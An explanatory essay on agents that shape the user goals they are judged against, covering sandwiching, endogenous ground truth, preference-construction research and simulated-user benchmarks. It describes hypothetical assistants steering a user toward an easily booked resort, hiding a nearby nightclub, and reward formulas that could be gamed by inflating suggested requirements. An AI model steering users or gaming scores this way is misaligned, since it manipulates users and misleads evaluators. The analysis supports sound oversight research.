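# When an AI agent influences the user goal it is judged against

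## How an agent's work is judged when there is no agreed right answer

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as web search or a booking site and often talking with the person who set the task. Developers and researchers evaluate agents by giving them tasks and scoring the results against a standard, called the ground truth. That standard is easy to name for a sum or a computer program. But much of what people now ask of agents, such as planning a trip, writing an essay or designing a website, has no answer that everyone would accept, so evaluators tend to ask whether the user got what she wanted. This standard is a problem if she worked out what she wanted while talking to the agent being evaluated.

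Suppose a user, Dana, asks an assistant to plan a week "somewhere quiet" and has decided nothing else. The assistant describes several kinds of place, and she chooses a mountain village. Suppose instead that she makes the same request to a different assistant, which promotes a resort it can book easily, and she chooses the resort. Each assistant then delivers what Dana says she wants, so an evaluator who judges them by whether she got it will rate them equally.

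Dana's goal, or intent, is the set of requirements she has for the trip at a given moment. Both assistants influenced that goal, meaning they changed it relative to some baseline, such as Dana planning alone. Influence may be welcome or unwelcome. The second assistant also seems to have steered Dana, meaning it influenced her toward a particular goal because that goal served the agent's score or someone else's aim. The evaluator's verdict does not reflect this difference between the assistants.

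### Scalable oversight and its referee

AI safety researchers had already been working on a related problem called scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI work that the supervisor cannot fully check. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. This was hard to study in 2022 because no model broadly exceeded human abilities.

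Ajeya Cotra had proposed sandwiching as a way round the obstacle in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method that doesn't rely on experts or anything experts have written. Only at the end do experts check how well the ordinary people did. Bowman and colleagues borrow Cotra's example, in which people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. If the participants failed, the experts would catch the mistakes before they harmed anyone outside the experiment.

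Bowman and colleagues then tried a reduced form of the design. They hired ten people, five for each of two multiple-choice tests, and used no experts because the tests came with answer keys. One test had specialised exam questions, and the other asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words under a five-minute limit, too short to read a story through. Participants could question a chat assistant however they chose. The researchers left one unusually strong performer out of each group's results, since the design needs people who lack something the model can supply. On the exam questions, the remaining participants averaged 57% alone and 75% with the assistant, while the model's best result by itself was 66%. On the stories, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%.

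Sandwiching depends on an answer key, or on whatever takes its place. The right answer to each question was fixed before any participant opened the chat, so nothing the assistant wrote could change it. The assistant could change the participants' minds, sometimes for the worse. Bowman and colleagues saw people accept false claims that sounded confident and plausible, and on the exam questions even the pooled answers with the highest possible confidence were right only 81% of the time. But whenever the assistant talked someone out of a right answer, the score went down. Human experts would be less secure judges than an answer key, since they have to look at the model's work and could in principle be misled by it too. Sandwiching addresses that risk by keeping the experts out until the end and by choosing people who can check the task unaided.

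### Why evaluators turn to the user's intent

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a good evaluation task as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Programming tasks often meet this standard because an evaluator can run the code and see whether it passes its tests. Research reports are harder to judge because experts may disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and a market scan and a scientific report call for different standards of sourcing.

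Dana's choice of where to spend her week is even further from having an answer key. Two travel agents could know every village and resort in the region and still disagree about where she should go without either being wrong, because the answer depends on what Dana wants, and she has not decided that yet.

So evaluators use the user's intent in place of an expert's answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) applies sandwiching to software. A non-expert asks for, say, a recipe-sharing site, a strong model writes the requirements document, and an evaluator counts how many of the user's true requirements, kept in a list, the document satisfies. The researchers call the user's intent the "golden standard". They worked it out from real websites and gave it to a language model playing the user. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the document, the average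 score rose from 0.359 after free-form conversation to 0.554 after a structured series of small choices. The gain is clear to interpret because the system's questions could not add or remove items from the list. The same is true of a small trial in which one hired non-expert worked through ten cases using requirements the researchers supplied.

Zhou and colleagues attribute vague requests to a "specification gap", in which the user has an intent but lacks the expertise or time to spell it out. This describes many users, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, argue that it leaves out people who have not yet formed an intent and need to see possible results before they can. They also grant that the assistant has more influence over users' intents when users construct them entirely in conversation. Dana comes close to doing this. Outside a laboratory, nobody has a list of her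 true requirements, so the evaluator has only what she says at the end, after she has talked to the assistant.

### Exogenous and endogenous ground truth

An exogenous ground truth is a standard fixed independently of the agent's actions. The exam keys and the requirements list that Zhou and colleagues used were both exogenous. An endogenous ground truth is a standard that the agent under evaluation has helped create, in this case a user goal shaped by the agent's suggestions.

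A goal can contain both exogenous requirements, which the assistant did not influence, and requirements it helped shape. Dana wanted "a week" and "somewhere quiet" before the conversation began, so an evaluator can hold either assistant to those requirements. A plan for four days beside a motorway fails regardless of what Dana now thinks of it. Dana added "in the mountains" later, with the assistant's help. An exogenous standard can still be a poor one. Anthropic reports, for example, that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the policy and came up with a better solution for the user than the test's designers had in mind.

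With an exogenous standard, a high score supports the conclusion that the agent met a requirement that would have been there whatever it did. An endogenous standard depends on the agent's own behavior, so a high score does not support that conclusion. The score still measures delivery, since an assistant that agrees on a village with Dana and then books a room in the wrong valley will lose marks. But a full mark may reflect good service, persuasion, or some of each, and the mark alone does not show the proportions.

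Agents are also harder to compare when they influence the goals they are judged against. The exam questions had the same answer key for everyone, but Dana's two assistants were judged against different standards, a village trip and a resort trip, and each had helped set its own. If one had scored higher, the evaluator could not have told whether it was better at planning trips or had an easier trip to plan.

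Dana's liking for the resort is poor evidence of what she would have thought of it had she seen the village first. One could object that she has lost nothing of value, since she is an adult who chose the resort and likes it, and that an evaluator who marks the assistant down seems to claim to know better than she does. This has some force as a judgment of her holiday, but the evaluator is judging the assistant. Watching Dana for longer may not help. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) point out in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that repeated selection is not necessarily evidence of a fixed and independent preference, because a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. If Dana asks for the resort again next year, she may have liked resorts all along, or the first conversation may still be influencing her.

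### When the score also trains the agent

Developers use scores to change agents as well as to describe them. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions, and its reward is a number that measures how well it has done. Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward. Zhou and colleagues, for example, trained their questioning system with a penalty that grew with the share of its questions that the simulated user answered with "DontCare". In training on human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers fit a second model to predict those judgements, then train the first to favour answers that the second rates highly.

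Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that existing methods represent what people want by a single reward function that never changes. But people's preferences change, and AI systems can help change them. If an agent can raise its score by shifting the user's goal, then training it with that score as the reward does not inherently favor better planning over shifting the goal.

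*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives something close to a formal counterpart of the exogenous standard. It considers an agent that learns what its reward function should be while acting to increase that reward. The learning process is "unriggable" if the agent cannot steer it toward a reward function that is easier to optimise. It is "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment. The paper shows that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and that the converse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough.

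The second definition shows when it is safe to ask Dana what she wants. If she had preferred mountains all along, a well-put question could have revealed that preference without changing it. But part of her goal did not exist before the conversation, so there was no fact about it for the assistant to learn. The second assistant did roughly what unriggability is meant to rule out, because the standard it was judged against moved toward the trip it could most easily arrange.

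### Misread goals and misled judges

Two other failures resemble this one but call for different remedies. In one, the goal is fixed and the agent misreads it, as it would if Dana had wanted mountains from the start and the assistant had booked the coast. Better questions would prevent that, although a fixed preference can be hard to read. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that in a simple model of repeated choice, a user with a certain constant bias behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment, so an observer who sees only their actions can only guess which is which. They also show that deliberate intervention can expose a different bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. Their aim throughout is to recover a true preference underneath the behaviour, but for much of Dana's goal no such preference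 existed.

Biechy and colleagues count sandwiching among the methods that assume people's choices reflect their true preferences. That describes the experiment with answer keys poorly, because the experiment was testing the participants' choices. The description is much more accurate for evaluations that use whatever goal the user ends up with as the standard.

The other failure is deceiving the judge about the quality of the work. Suppose the assistant tells Dana the resort is quiet when there is a nightclub next door. She approves the plan because she mistakenly believes it meets her goal. A commenter on Cotra's post, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, thought this was by far the most likely way for such work to go wrong, because people cannot reliably evaluate outcomes and so get systems designed to look good to supervisors without being good. Sandwiching suits this problem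 well, because a competent expert who checked the booking would find the nightclub.

Dana's second assistant, as first described, can describe the resort accurately and at length without ever mentioning the mountains. When Dana then says that she got what she wanted, she is right, and an expert with unlimited time to inspect the booking would agree with her. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant, whose training rewarded her future satisfaction, soothes her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits, and she ends up truly satisfied with a routine of unhealthy eating. The earlier Alice might have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the earlier or the later Alice should have authority over the assistant, and checking its work more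 carefully would not settle that question.

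## How people form goals while working with an assistant

Dana added "in the mountains" to her goal only while she was talking to an assistant. Psychologists who study decisions have collected evidence for decades that people often work out what they prefer while someone is asking them. Economists, by contrast, have traditionally assumed that people already have preferences, which their choices and answers reveal.

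### How a method of asking can help produce the answer

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews much of this evidence. Theories of rational choice assume that people will rank options in the same order when asked about their preferences in two equivalent ways, a principle called procedure invariance. People often violate it when the options are complex or unfamiliar. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) attributes this to limited mental capacity, which often leaves people without well-defined preferences, so they construct them using whatever strategy suits the task.

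The classic demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), paired bets with about the same average value but different risks. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average value of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average value of $3.94.

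In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, one safer and one riskier, and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but the students chose the safer bet 51% of the time and asked more for it only 12% of the time. In 42.5% of cases they chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, and in 3% they did the opposite. Random mistakes would have produced these two inconsistencies about equally often.

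Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the two tasks led students to use the same information differently. A student setting a price starts from the amount he could win and adjusts it downward, usually by too little, so a $16 prize raises the price he sets. A student making a choice has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight. Later work supports this explanation. Slovic reports that reversals fell from 41% to 24% when experimenters replaced cash prizes with things like a cinema pass or a dinner for two, as one would expect if asking for a price makes people attend to money.

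The effect persisted when people played for real money, with 11 of 14 men reversing their preferences at least once. The experimenters then pressed those 11 to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after seeing how someone could exploit their answers to take money from them repeatedly. The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals again on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Economists eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Dana is planning one holiday and faces no penalty for inconsistent answers.

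### Whether choosing changes what people like

Making a choice may itself affect a person's preferences. Psychologists have studied this since 1956 with the free-choice experiment, in which participants rate several items, choose between two of them and then rate them all again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. For decades psychologists took this "spreading" as evidence that choosing changes what people like.

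In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) argued that spreading can appear even when nobody's liking has changed. Suppose Dana's steady liking is 7.5 out of ten for a mountain village and 6.5 for a lakeside town, but she rates them hastily and gives both a 7. If someone then asks her to choose, she will probably take the village, because she likes it more. When she rates the two again, her ratings will on average be close to 7.5 and 6.5. The gap has grown by about a point, although her liking has not changed, because the first ratings missed a preference that her choice reflected.

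Other researchers dispute how much this explains. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the mathematical result behind the critique is incorrect as stated, though a version of it can be recovered. They also note that spreading occurs in "blind" choices, where people do not know which item they are picking and so cannot be expressing a liking for it. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports an experiment that asked participants to compare the items directly and found no evidence of change. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled the studies whose designs avoid the flaw and concluded that choices do change preferences. That pooled result probably deserves more weight than a single null finding, but it does not show that the effect sizes from the original design are accurate.

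*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) surveys this literature and reports that choice changes preferences most often when the initial preferences are weak or uncertain. Testing this finding with the improved designs is especially important because people who are unsure what they like also give noisier ratings, which produce false spreading. If the finding holds, it applies to Dana, who had no view about mountains or resorts when she began.

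In an experiment close to Dana's situation, participants rated holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them again immediately and three years later. According to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*, they still rated the places they had chosen more highly after three years, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than had a computer make it. The comparison with the computer does not by itself rule out Chen and Risen's account, which also predicts no spreading when a computer chooses, because the computer's pick carries no information about what the participant likes. But if the effect is real, Dana may come to like the resort more because she picked it, and may still do so long after the holiday.

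### Learning what one wants from an attempt at it

Bets and ratings take seconds, but research on design and writing describes a longer process in which people find out what they want by looking at attempts to provide it. Donald Schön described practitioners who understand, solve and redefine a problem all at once, in a kind of conversation with the situation. Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross described problem and solution as co-evolving, so that a designer who sketches a solution also learns what the problem is. Linda Flower and John Hayes described writers as building a network of goals, from general to specific.

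Kim and colleagues draw on this work and give the example of a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal, and she feels it is wrong but cannot explain why. When asked what tone she wants, she doesn't know. She finds the next draft too emotional and a toned-down version too distant. Several turns later, she realises that she wants the essay to be revealing but restrained. She could not have given that answer when first asked about tone. But she reached it by reacting to two drafts that the assistant happened to write. If it had tried a comic version, she might have settled on dry humour and been just as sure.

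Mathematicians behaved similarly when Google DeepMind gave them AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly rewrites a program to raise a score the user defines. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 senior mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Most participants typed a short description of the problem and let an AI assistant turn it into a full experiment. One said it would be "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". They tended to run brief trials, check the results and revise the specification before starting a run of several days.

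Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking" and observe that participants were experimenting both to learn about the mathematics and to learn what AlphaEvolve could handle. Its developers had found, for instance, that it did better on one geometry problem when they asked for a time-limited search instead of asking directly for the best arrangement of points. They put such lessons into the assistant's instructions so that it would guide users toward framings that suited the system.

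This was a sensible way to help. The mathematicians often knew what result would count as interesting, and they could inspect a solution and see that the program had cheated, so reframing the task did not have to change their goals. Dana is in a weaker position. If her assistant guides her toward trips it can book easily, it is also framing the task to suit the system, but she may have no independent idea of a good holiday to check the result against. The study cannot show how much the mathematicians' goals would have differed without AlphaEvolve, because it had no comparison group and the participants also discussed their problems with the team that built AlphaEvolve.

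### Where suggestions enter the goal

An assistant can affect Dana's goal at several points in an ordinary conversation. Much of the evidence comes from bets and surveys, so applying it to her requires some inference.

The options people hear about influence the goals they form. A mountain village can lead Dana to add "in the mountains" to her requirements only if someone mentions it. Her view of an option also depends on what she compares it with. A resort may seem quiet on its own but less quiet beside a village with one street. One of the men in the betting experiment said his view of a bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

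The order in which options appear may also affect the user's goal. Kanwal and Tran note that survey researchers have documented effects of question order as well as wording. One possible reason is that people tend to adjust too little from a starting point. If Dana first sees a resort at $3,000, she may settle on "under $2,500" as a sensible limit, whereas a guesthouse at $700 might have led her to a limit of $1,000. Either figure could become the budget in her goal.

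A draft introduces many requirements at once. If the assistant produces a complete itinerary with a hire car, Dana may change the hotel but leave the car, then reject a village because it has no parking, even though she never decided that she wanted a driving holiday. People can also leave a draft unchanged because they don't realise they can edit it. One of the mathematicians admitted learning only the day before that manual editing was possible. A default, an option that takes effect unless the user changes it, can become part of a goal in the same way.

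Even questions that sound neutral influence what a user wants. If the assistant asks "Mountains or coast?", Dana may form a requirement about landscape and not consider cities. Her preference may also depend on whether she is asked which trip she would choose or what she would pay for each. Slovic describes an experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer, and also said how much money each was worth to them. In 41% of cases, people chose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Dana might likewise choose the quieter place but be willing to pay more for the one with a spa.

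A user may keep applying a reason the assistant gave for one recommendation when judging other options. If the assistant points out that Dana would not have to cook at the resort, she may adopt "no cooking" as a requirement and use it to rule out a cottage she had not yet considered. Slovic reviews evidence that people look for reasons that justify a choice, and that different ways of presenting the options bring different reasons to mind. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who concluded that if patients construct their preferences while a doctor is informing them, a doctor who sets out the options and leaves the decision to the patient is still helping to make that decision, and ought to do so consciously and without domination.

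Finally, the assistant may summarise what Dana wants. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat tool that infers a user's goals from the conversation, merges them and shows how well each reply meets them. In a writing study with 20 people, participants spent less time and effort reaching their goals with the tool than with an ordinary chat interface. Showing users the inferred goals can protect them, since Dana might see "hire car" on the list and object. But inferring and merging goals involve judgement. If she has said "nothing too remote" and later "in the mountains", the summary "mountain resort with good road access" covers both and adds a requirement for good road access. Once she replies "yes, that's right", the summary is her stated goal, and an evaluator may well use it as the standard.

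### Information, discovery, construction and steering

These steps can change Dana's goal in different kinds of ways. One is that she may learn something. If the assistant correctly tells her that building work will make the coast noisy all summer, she decides against the coast because she still wants quiet. She would probably have done the same no matter who told her.

In goal discovery, the user recognises a requirement she was already disposed to accept. Dana sees a photograph of a high valley and remembers how badly she sleeps in the heat. Cool nights already mattered to her, but she had not thought to mention them. In goal construction, the interaction helps create the requirement, and a different interaction might have created a different one. Dana may want mountains mainly because the assistant described a mountain village well, and she would have wanted a lake if it had described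 one equally well.

Whether an assistant is steering a user depends on why it influences them in a particular direction. The second assistant can steer Dana toward the resort with accurate information, by telling her about the noise on the coast but not the noise at the resort. It can also steer her by helping her discover her own wishes, if it draws out only those the resort satisfies. But an assistant that would score equally well whatever she chose may help her construct a new requirement without steering her.

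### Whether discovery can be told from construction

The distinction between discovery and construction would be very useful to an evaluator, who could credit an assistant for the requirements Dana discovered and look more closely at the ones it helped construct. The distinction depends on people already having latent preferences, and researchers disagree about how often they do.

Simonson's *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* accepts that construction often plays an important role, but argues that much of the evidence for it reflects the difficulty of judging an attribute on its own, which leads people to rely on whatever comparison is available. His *The Synthesis of Preference* argues more broadly that experimenters have exaggerated construction by using methods likely to produce it, and that people often have inherent preferences, some of them dormant. The betting experiments give him some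 support, because Lichtenstein and Slovic matched the average values of the bets in each pair, which removed the most obvious reason to prefer one. Dana's dislike of heat might be more robust than a student's preference between bets worth an average of $3.95 and $3.94.

*Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that theories of construction can accommodate stable preferences, and that it is unclear what makes a preference "inherent". A transcript from one of the betting interviews shows why stability proves little. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but had priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. His choices consistently favored the safer bet while his prices consistently favored the riskier one, so either measure alone would have suggested a firm preference.

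The obvious checks have similar problems. Dana could say whether "in the mountains" feels like something she had always wanted, but the two men who refused to change their answers were also sure those answers were true to their feelings. She might still like the mountains next year, but that would prove little if choosing can change a person's ratings for three years. Even enjoying the trip would not settle the question, because, as the reply to Simonson points out, constructing a preference can affect how people experience a thing as well as how much they expect to like it.

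A transcript of the conversation also won't show whether a user discovered an intent or constructed it. Kim and colleagues designed their simulated users to discover intents, not construct them. However, these users can't voice an intent until it comes up in the conversation, so Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they appear to construct intents from whatever the assistant mentions. A real user's transcript would be ambiguous in the same way.

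A better test is whether Dana would form the same requirement in a different conversation. If she would arrive at "somewhere cool" whether the assistant began with mountains, lakes or a question about how she sleeps, it makes sense to say she discovered it. If she would end up with a different requirement each time, she constructed it. Researchers can't run this test on Dana, because the first conversation would affect the second, but they can approximate it by giving similar people different conversations. Even then, the answer will be a matter of degree. She may be equally disposed to accept mountains or a lake, depending on which she sees first, in which case "in the mountains" meets the definitions of both discovery and construction. Broad requirements such as "quiet" seem more likely to stay the same across conversations than specific ones such as "a village with a stream", so an evaluator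 would do better to apply the distinction to each requirement than to her goal as a whole.

*Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) suggests a different task for requirements that do not survive. It compares measuring such preferences to architecture, because the person asking helps build a set of values rather than uncovering an existing one, and it proposes a "building code" to guard against faults in the process. An evaluator who followed this advice would ask whether Dana saw real alternatives and understood the trade-offs, instead of looking for a hidden answer to match. But a sound process could still leave her wanting either the mountains or the lake, so it would not give the evaluator a standard independent of the assistant.

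## How simulated users represent goals that change

A simulated user is a language model or script that plays the user's part in an evaluation or in training. Developers use simulated users because recruiting people for thousands of conversations is slow and expensive. They can also reset a simulated user to its state before the conversation and have it talk to a different assistant, which they can't do with a person like Dana. Comparing the conversations could show how much an assistant's suggestions shape the user's goal, provided the simulation's designers let the assistant change that goal.

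### Goals that are complete from the start

In a common design, the simulated user has a planted goal, which the designer writes in full before the conversation and hides from the agent. The agent has to find it out by asking. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer-service agents for a shop and an airline this way, with GPT-4 playing the customers. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the shop's records is the return of the bottle and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

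The designers tried to ensure that each task could end only one way. They wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, and rewrote it to remove ambiguities, trying each shop task more than 40 times. If an instruction left out the payment method, for example, the customer might name a different one in each trial, which would change the shop's final records. That variation is a flaw in a test that compares records, but a real customer who hadn't settled on a payment method might follow the agent's suggestion. The editing that made the scores reliable therefore also removed parts of the goal that an agent could have influenced.

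In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used planted goals to train assistants as well as test them, and included more open-ended tasks. For the writing task, they summarised each of a set of Medium articles as a brief for a simulated user. When the conversation ends, a program measures how closely the wording of the finished document matches the original article. To score a single reply, the method simulates ways the conversation might continue and averages the results, so a question can earn credit if it leads to a better draft a turn or two later. The rest of the reward is a length penalty and a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, neither of which depends on the goal.

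This training encourages an assistant to influence the conversation, but the target article stays the same. If the assistant suggests an anecdote, adding it raises the document's score only when it brings the document closer to that article. Wu and colleagues also tested their assistant with 201 people and reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and 10.4% less time spent. Those participants had no hidden article to match, so a suggested anecdote could become part of what they wanted.

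*AcCoRD* (2026), a test that covers shopping and travel, uses goals that are written in advance but look more changeable. Its simulated users deflect general questions and mention some preferences only when the agent raises the exact attribute. They also don't reveal their fallback until the agent tells them that their first choice is unavailable. For example, the designers wrote a lakeside town into a traveller's instructions, to be revealed only if the mountains were unavailable. Someone reading the transcript could easily think the agent had persuaded her to change her mind.

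### Goals the user has yet to discover

Kim and colleagues designed DiscoverLLM for users who can't yet answer a clarifying question. Each simulated user has one or more trees of requirements that run from broad to specific, and at first is aware of only a few broad ones. They build the trees from finished work, such as a story, a news article or a drawing. A language model lists the requirements the work satisfies, rewrites them in progressively vaguer forms, and links each vague requirement to the more specific ones beneath it. A typical piece yields about 27 requirements.

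Let I(t) be the set of requirements the user has discovered by turn t. The refinement set, F(t), contains the requirements she could discover next, which are the undiscovered ones directly beneath those in I(t). A reply "engages" a requirement in F(t) if it asks specifically about that requirement or shows her something that satisfies it. I(t+1) then contains everything in I(t) plus every requirement in F(t) that the reply engaged. The user never drops a requirement, and she can state only those she has discovered.

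The reward for a reply has two parts. The first is R_d = |I(t+1)| − |I(t)|, where |I(t)| is the number of requirements in I(t), so the assistant earns one point for each newly discovered requirement. The second is a length penalty, which in most of the training subtracts 0.001 points for each token (a word or part of a word) beyond the first 250, up to one point.

Suppose a designer builds a simulated user, Dana, from a finished plan for a week in a four-room guesthouse in a high valley. The top of her goal tree is "somewhere quiet", which she knows she wants. That goal branches into "in the mountains", which leads to "in a high valley", and "few other guests", which leads to "a guesthouse with four rooms".

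The assistant first asks Dana what kind of quiet place she would like. The question doesn't mention mountains or other guests, so she has no answer and the reward is zero. The assistant then describes a lakeside town and a mountain village in 400 tokens. Dana discovers "in the mountains", which is worth one point, and the extra 150 tokens reduce the reward by 0.15, to 0.85. Next, the assistant proposes a four-room guesthouse in a high valley, in 350 tokens. Dana discovers "in a high valley" and "few other guests". When a reply satisfies a requirement, the simulator also checks the requirements beneath it, so she discovers "a guesthouse with four rooms" in the same turn. The reward for that reply is 3 − 0.10 = 2.90.

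An assistant that keeps promoting coastal resorts would eventually lead this Dana to realise that she wants mountains. If a reply misses a requirement but offers a related alternative, such as the coast instead of the mountains, the simulator adds 0.25 to a running total for that requirement. When the total passes a threshold, which the simulator draws at random between 0 and 1, the requirement moves from undiscovered to "emerging" and the total resets to zero. Passing the threshold a second time makes the requirement discovered. If the threshold for "in the mountains" is 0.4, Dana discovers that requirement after four replies that each describe a coastal resort. Kim and colleagues included this rule because people learn what they want partly by seeing what they don't want. That is a sensible assumption about someone with a latent wish for mountains, but it gives Dana no way to come to prefer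 a resort.

The choice of simulator affects which assistants score well. Kim and colleagues ran the CollabLLM assistant with their own simulated users. On a test of only ten travel plans, it scored 48.7 for discovery, below the 57.8 of the model it was trained from. They attribute its weak results to its tendency to ask clarifying questions, which these users often can't answer. One version of their own assistant scored 63.2 on the same test.

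### Goals that change on a schedule

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) asked whether models can keep up with a user who changes her mind. They represent a goal as a task with a set of details, such as finding a restaurant in a given city with a given cuisine. In a reveal, the user mentions a detail for the first time, such as being vegan. In a revision, she replaces a detail, such as asking for Brooklyn instead of New York. In a task switch, she moves on to a related task, such as booking the restaurant she found, and keeps some of the details.

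The researchers write each conversation backwards, starting with a problem that has a known answer and making it the user's final request. A language model then invents earlier tasks that could have led up to it, along with wrong details for the user to correct later. Suppose the original problem asks for the cost of six tickets at $4 each. The user might first ask how many tickets her group needs, then ask for the total at $5 each, then correct the price to $4. The user always ends with the original problem, whatever the tested model said earlier, so the researchers can check that model's final answer against the known answer, which is $24 in this example.

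Most models did clearly worse in these conversations than when they received the whole problem at once. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after two changes of each kind. It also fell from 80% to 71% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Task switches lowered arithmetic scores the most. Two switches alone brought GPT 5.5 down to 87.5%, compared with 96% for two reveals and 97% for two revisions. Reminding the model of the user's full current goal at every turn recovered only part of the loss. On database queries with task switches, the reminders raised GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it received the whole problem at once.

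These findings are useful for judging whether a model can follow a user's goal, but not whether it can shape one, because in the main experiments a program wrote the user's turns from the script without using the model's replies as input. A simulated Dana on such a script would say "actually, the mountains" in her fourth message even if the assistant had praised the coast in its last three replies. An optional version lets a language model adapt her wording to the previous reply, but the script still determines what she asks for. DiscoverLLM makes the opposite simplification by having its users' goals develop only in response to the assistant. A real Dana might change her mind because of something the assistant wrote or something outside the conversation, such as a phone call from her sister.

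### Why these users cannot be steered

The assistant has some freedom in all three designs. It can draw out a planted goal quickly or slowly, and it can affect the order in which a DiscoverLLM user discovers her requirements. Because those conversations last only five turns, it can also affect which requirements she discovers at all. An assistant could exploit this by exploring only the branches it can serve easily. The discovery score would show how many requirements it had missed, but not whether those were the ones that were harder to serve.

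The assistant cannot change where the user's goal leads. The planted instruction, the finished work behind the tree, or the last line of the script determines that before the conversation begins. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that, because they model discovery rather than construction, the assistant can raise only possibilities to which users are already disposed, "not direct them to new ones".

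An assistant that promotes resorts will score badly if the designer has given the simulated Dana the goal of a mountain holiday. It will score well if her goal is a resort holiday, but so will any assistant that listens. Trying to steer Dana can lower an assistant's score, but because nothing it says can change what she wants, the score doesn't distinguish an assistant that would steer real people from one that is merely bad at listening.

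A fixed end point still has the advantage of being a ground truth that the assistant cannot influence, so a high score is good evidence that the assistant met the user's requirements. The same score is weaker evidence that an assistant helps undecided people well, because its influence on their goals matters too.

### What the discovery reward would favour in a suggestible user

Kim and colleagues calculated their reward only for users with fixed trees. They did not test it on more suggestible users, but we can infer from the formula what it would encourage. If a user adopted every requirement the assistant mentioned, F(t) would contain anything the assistant could think of, and R_d would be the number of new requirements in the reply. An assistant that listed 20 attractive features of a holiday in 250 tokens would earn 20 points, while one that helped Dana realise that she sleeps badly in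 the heat would earn one. The length penalty would hardly matter, since it can never exceed the reward for one requirement.

The formula gives equal credit for "in the mountains" and "at a resort". But a resort may have more features for a user to adopt than a village does, such as a pool, a spa, a shuttle bus and a choice of meal plans. An assistant trained on this reward would score higher by moving users toward the holiday with more features. It would also lose a point each time a user dropped a requirement, which would discourage it from pointing out that Dana doesn't need a hire car.

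DiscoverLLM's training did not create this incentive, because its simulated users give no credit for suggestions unrelated to their trees. The incentive could arise if the same reward were used on real conversations, or on simulated users whose goals can change in response to suggestions. Real users refuse many suggestions, which would weaken the incentive but not necessarily remove it.

### DiscoverLLM with 75 writers

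Kim and colleagues also tested their assistant on 75 people, who each worked on a story, a poem or a personal essay for at least eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the original model, the same model with instructions to help users explore, or the DiscoverLLM version. In the DiscoverLLM group, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the model with instructions. If each group had 25 people, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person.

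Even a larger gap in satisfaction would not show whether the assistant had helped writers discover what they wanted or steered them toward something new, because a writer may be just as pleased with a tone she adopted because the assistant suggested it as with one she had wanted all along. Some participants felt that the assistant had "anticipated what I was thinking". That could be a sign of discovery, but people who accept a suggestion may also come to feel that the idea was already theirs.

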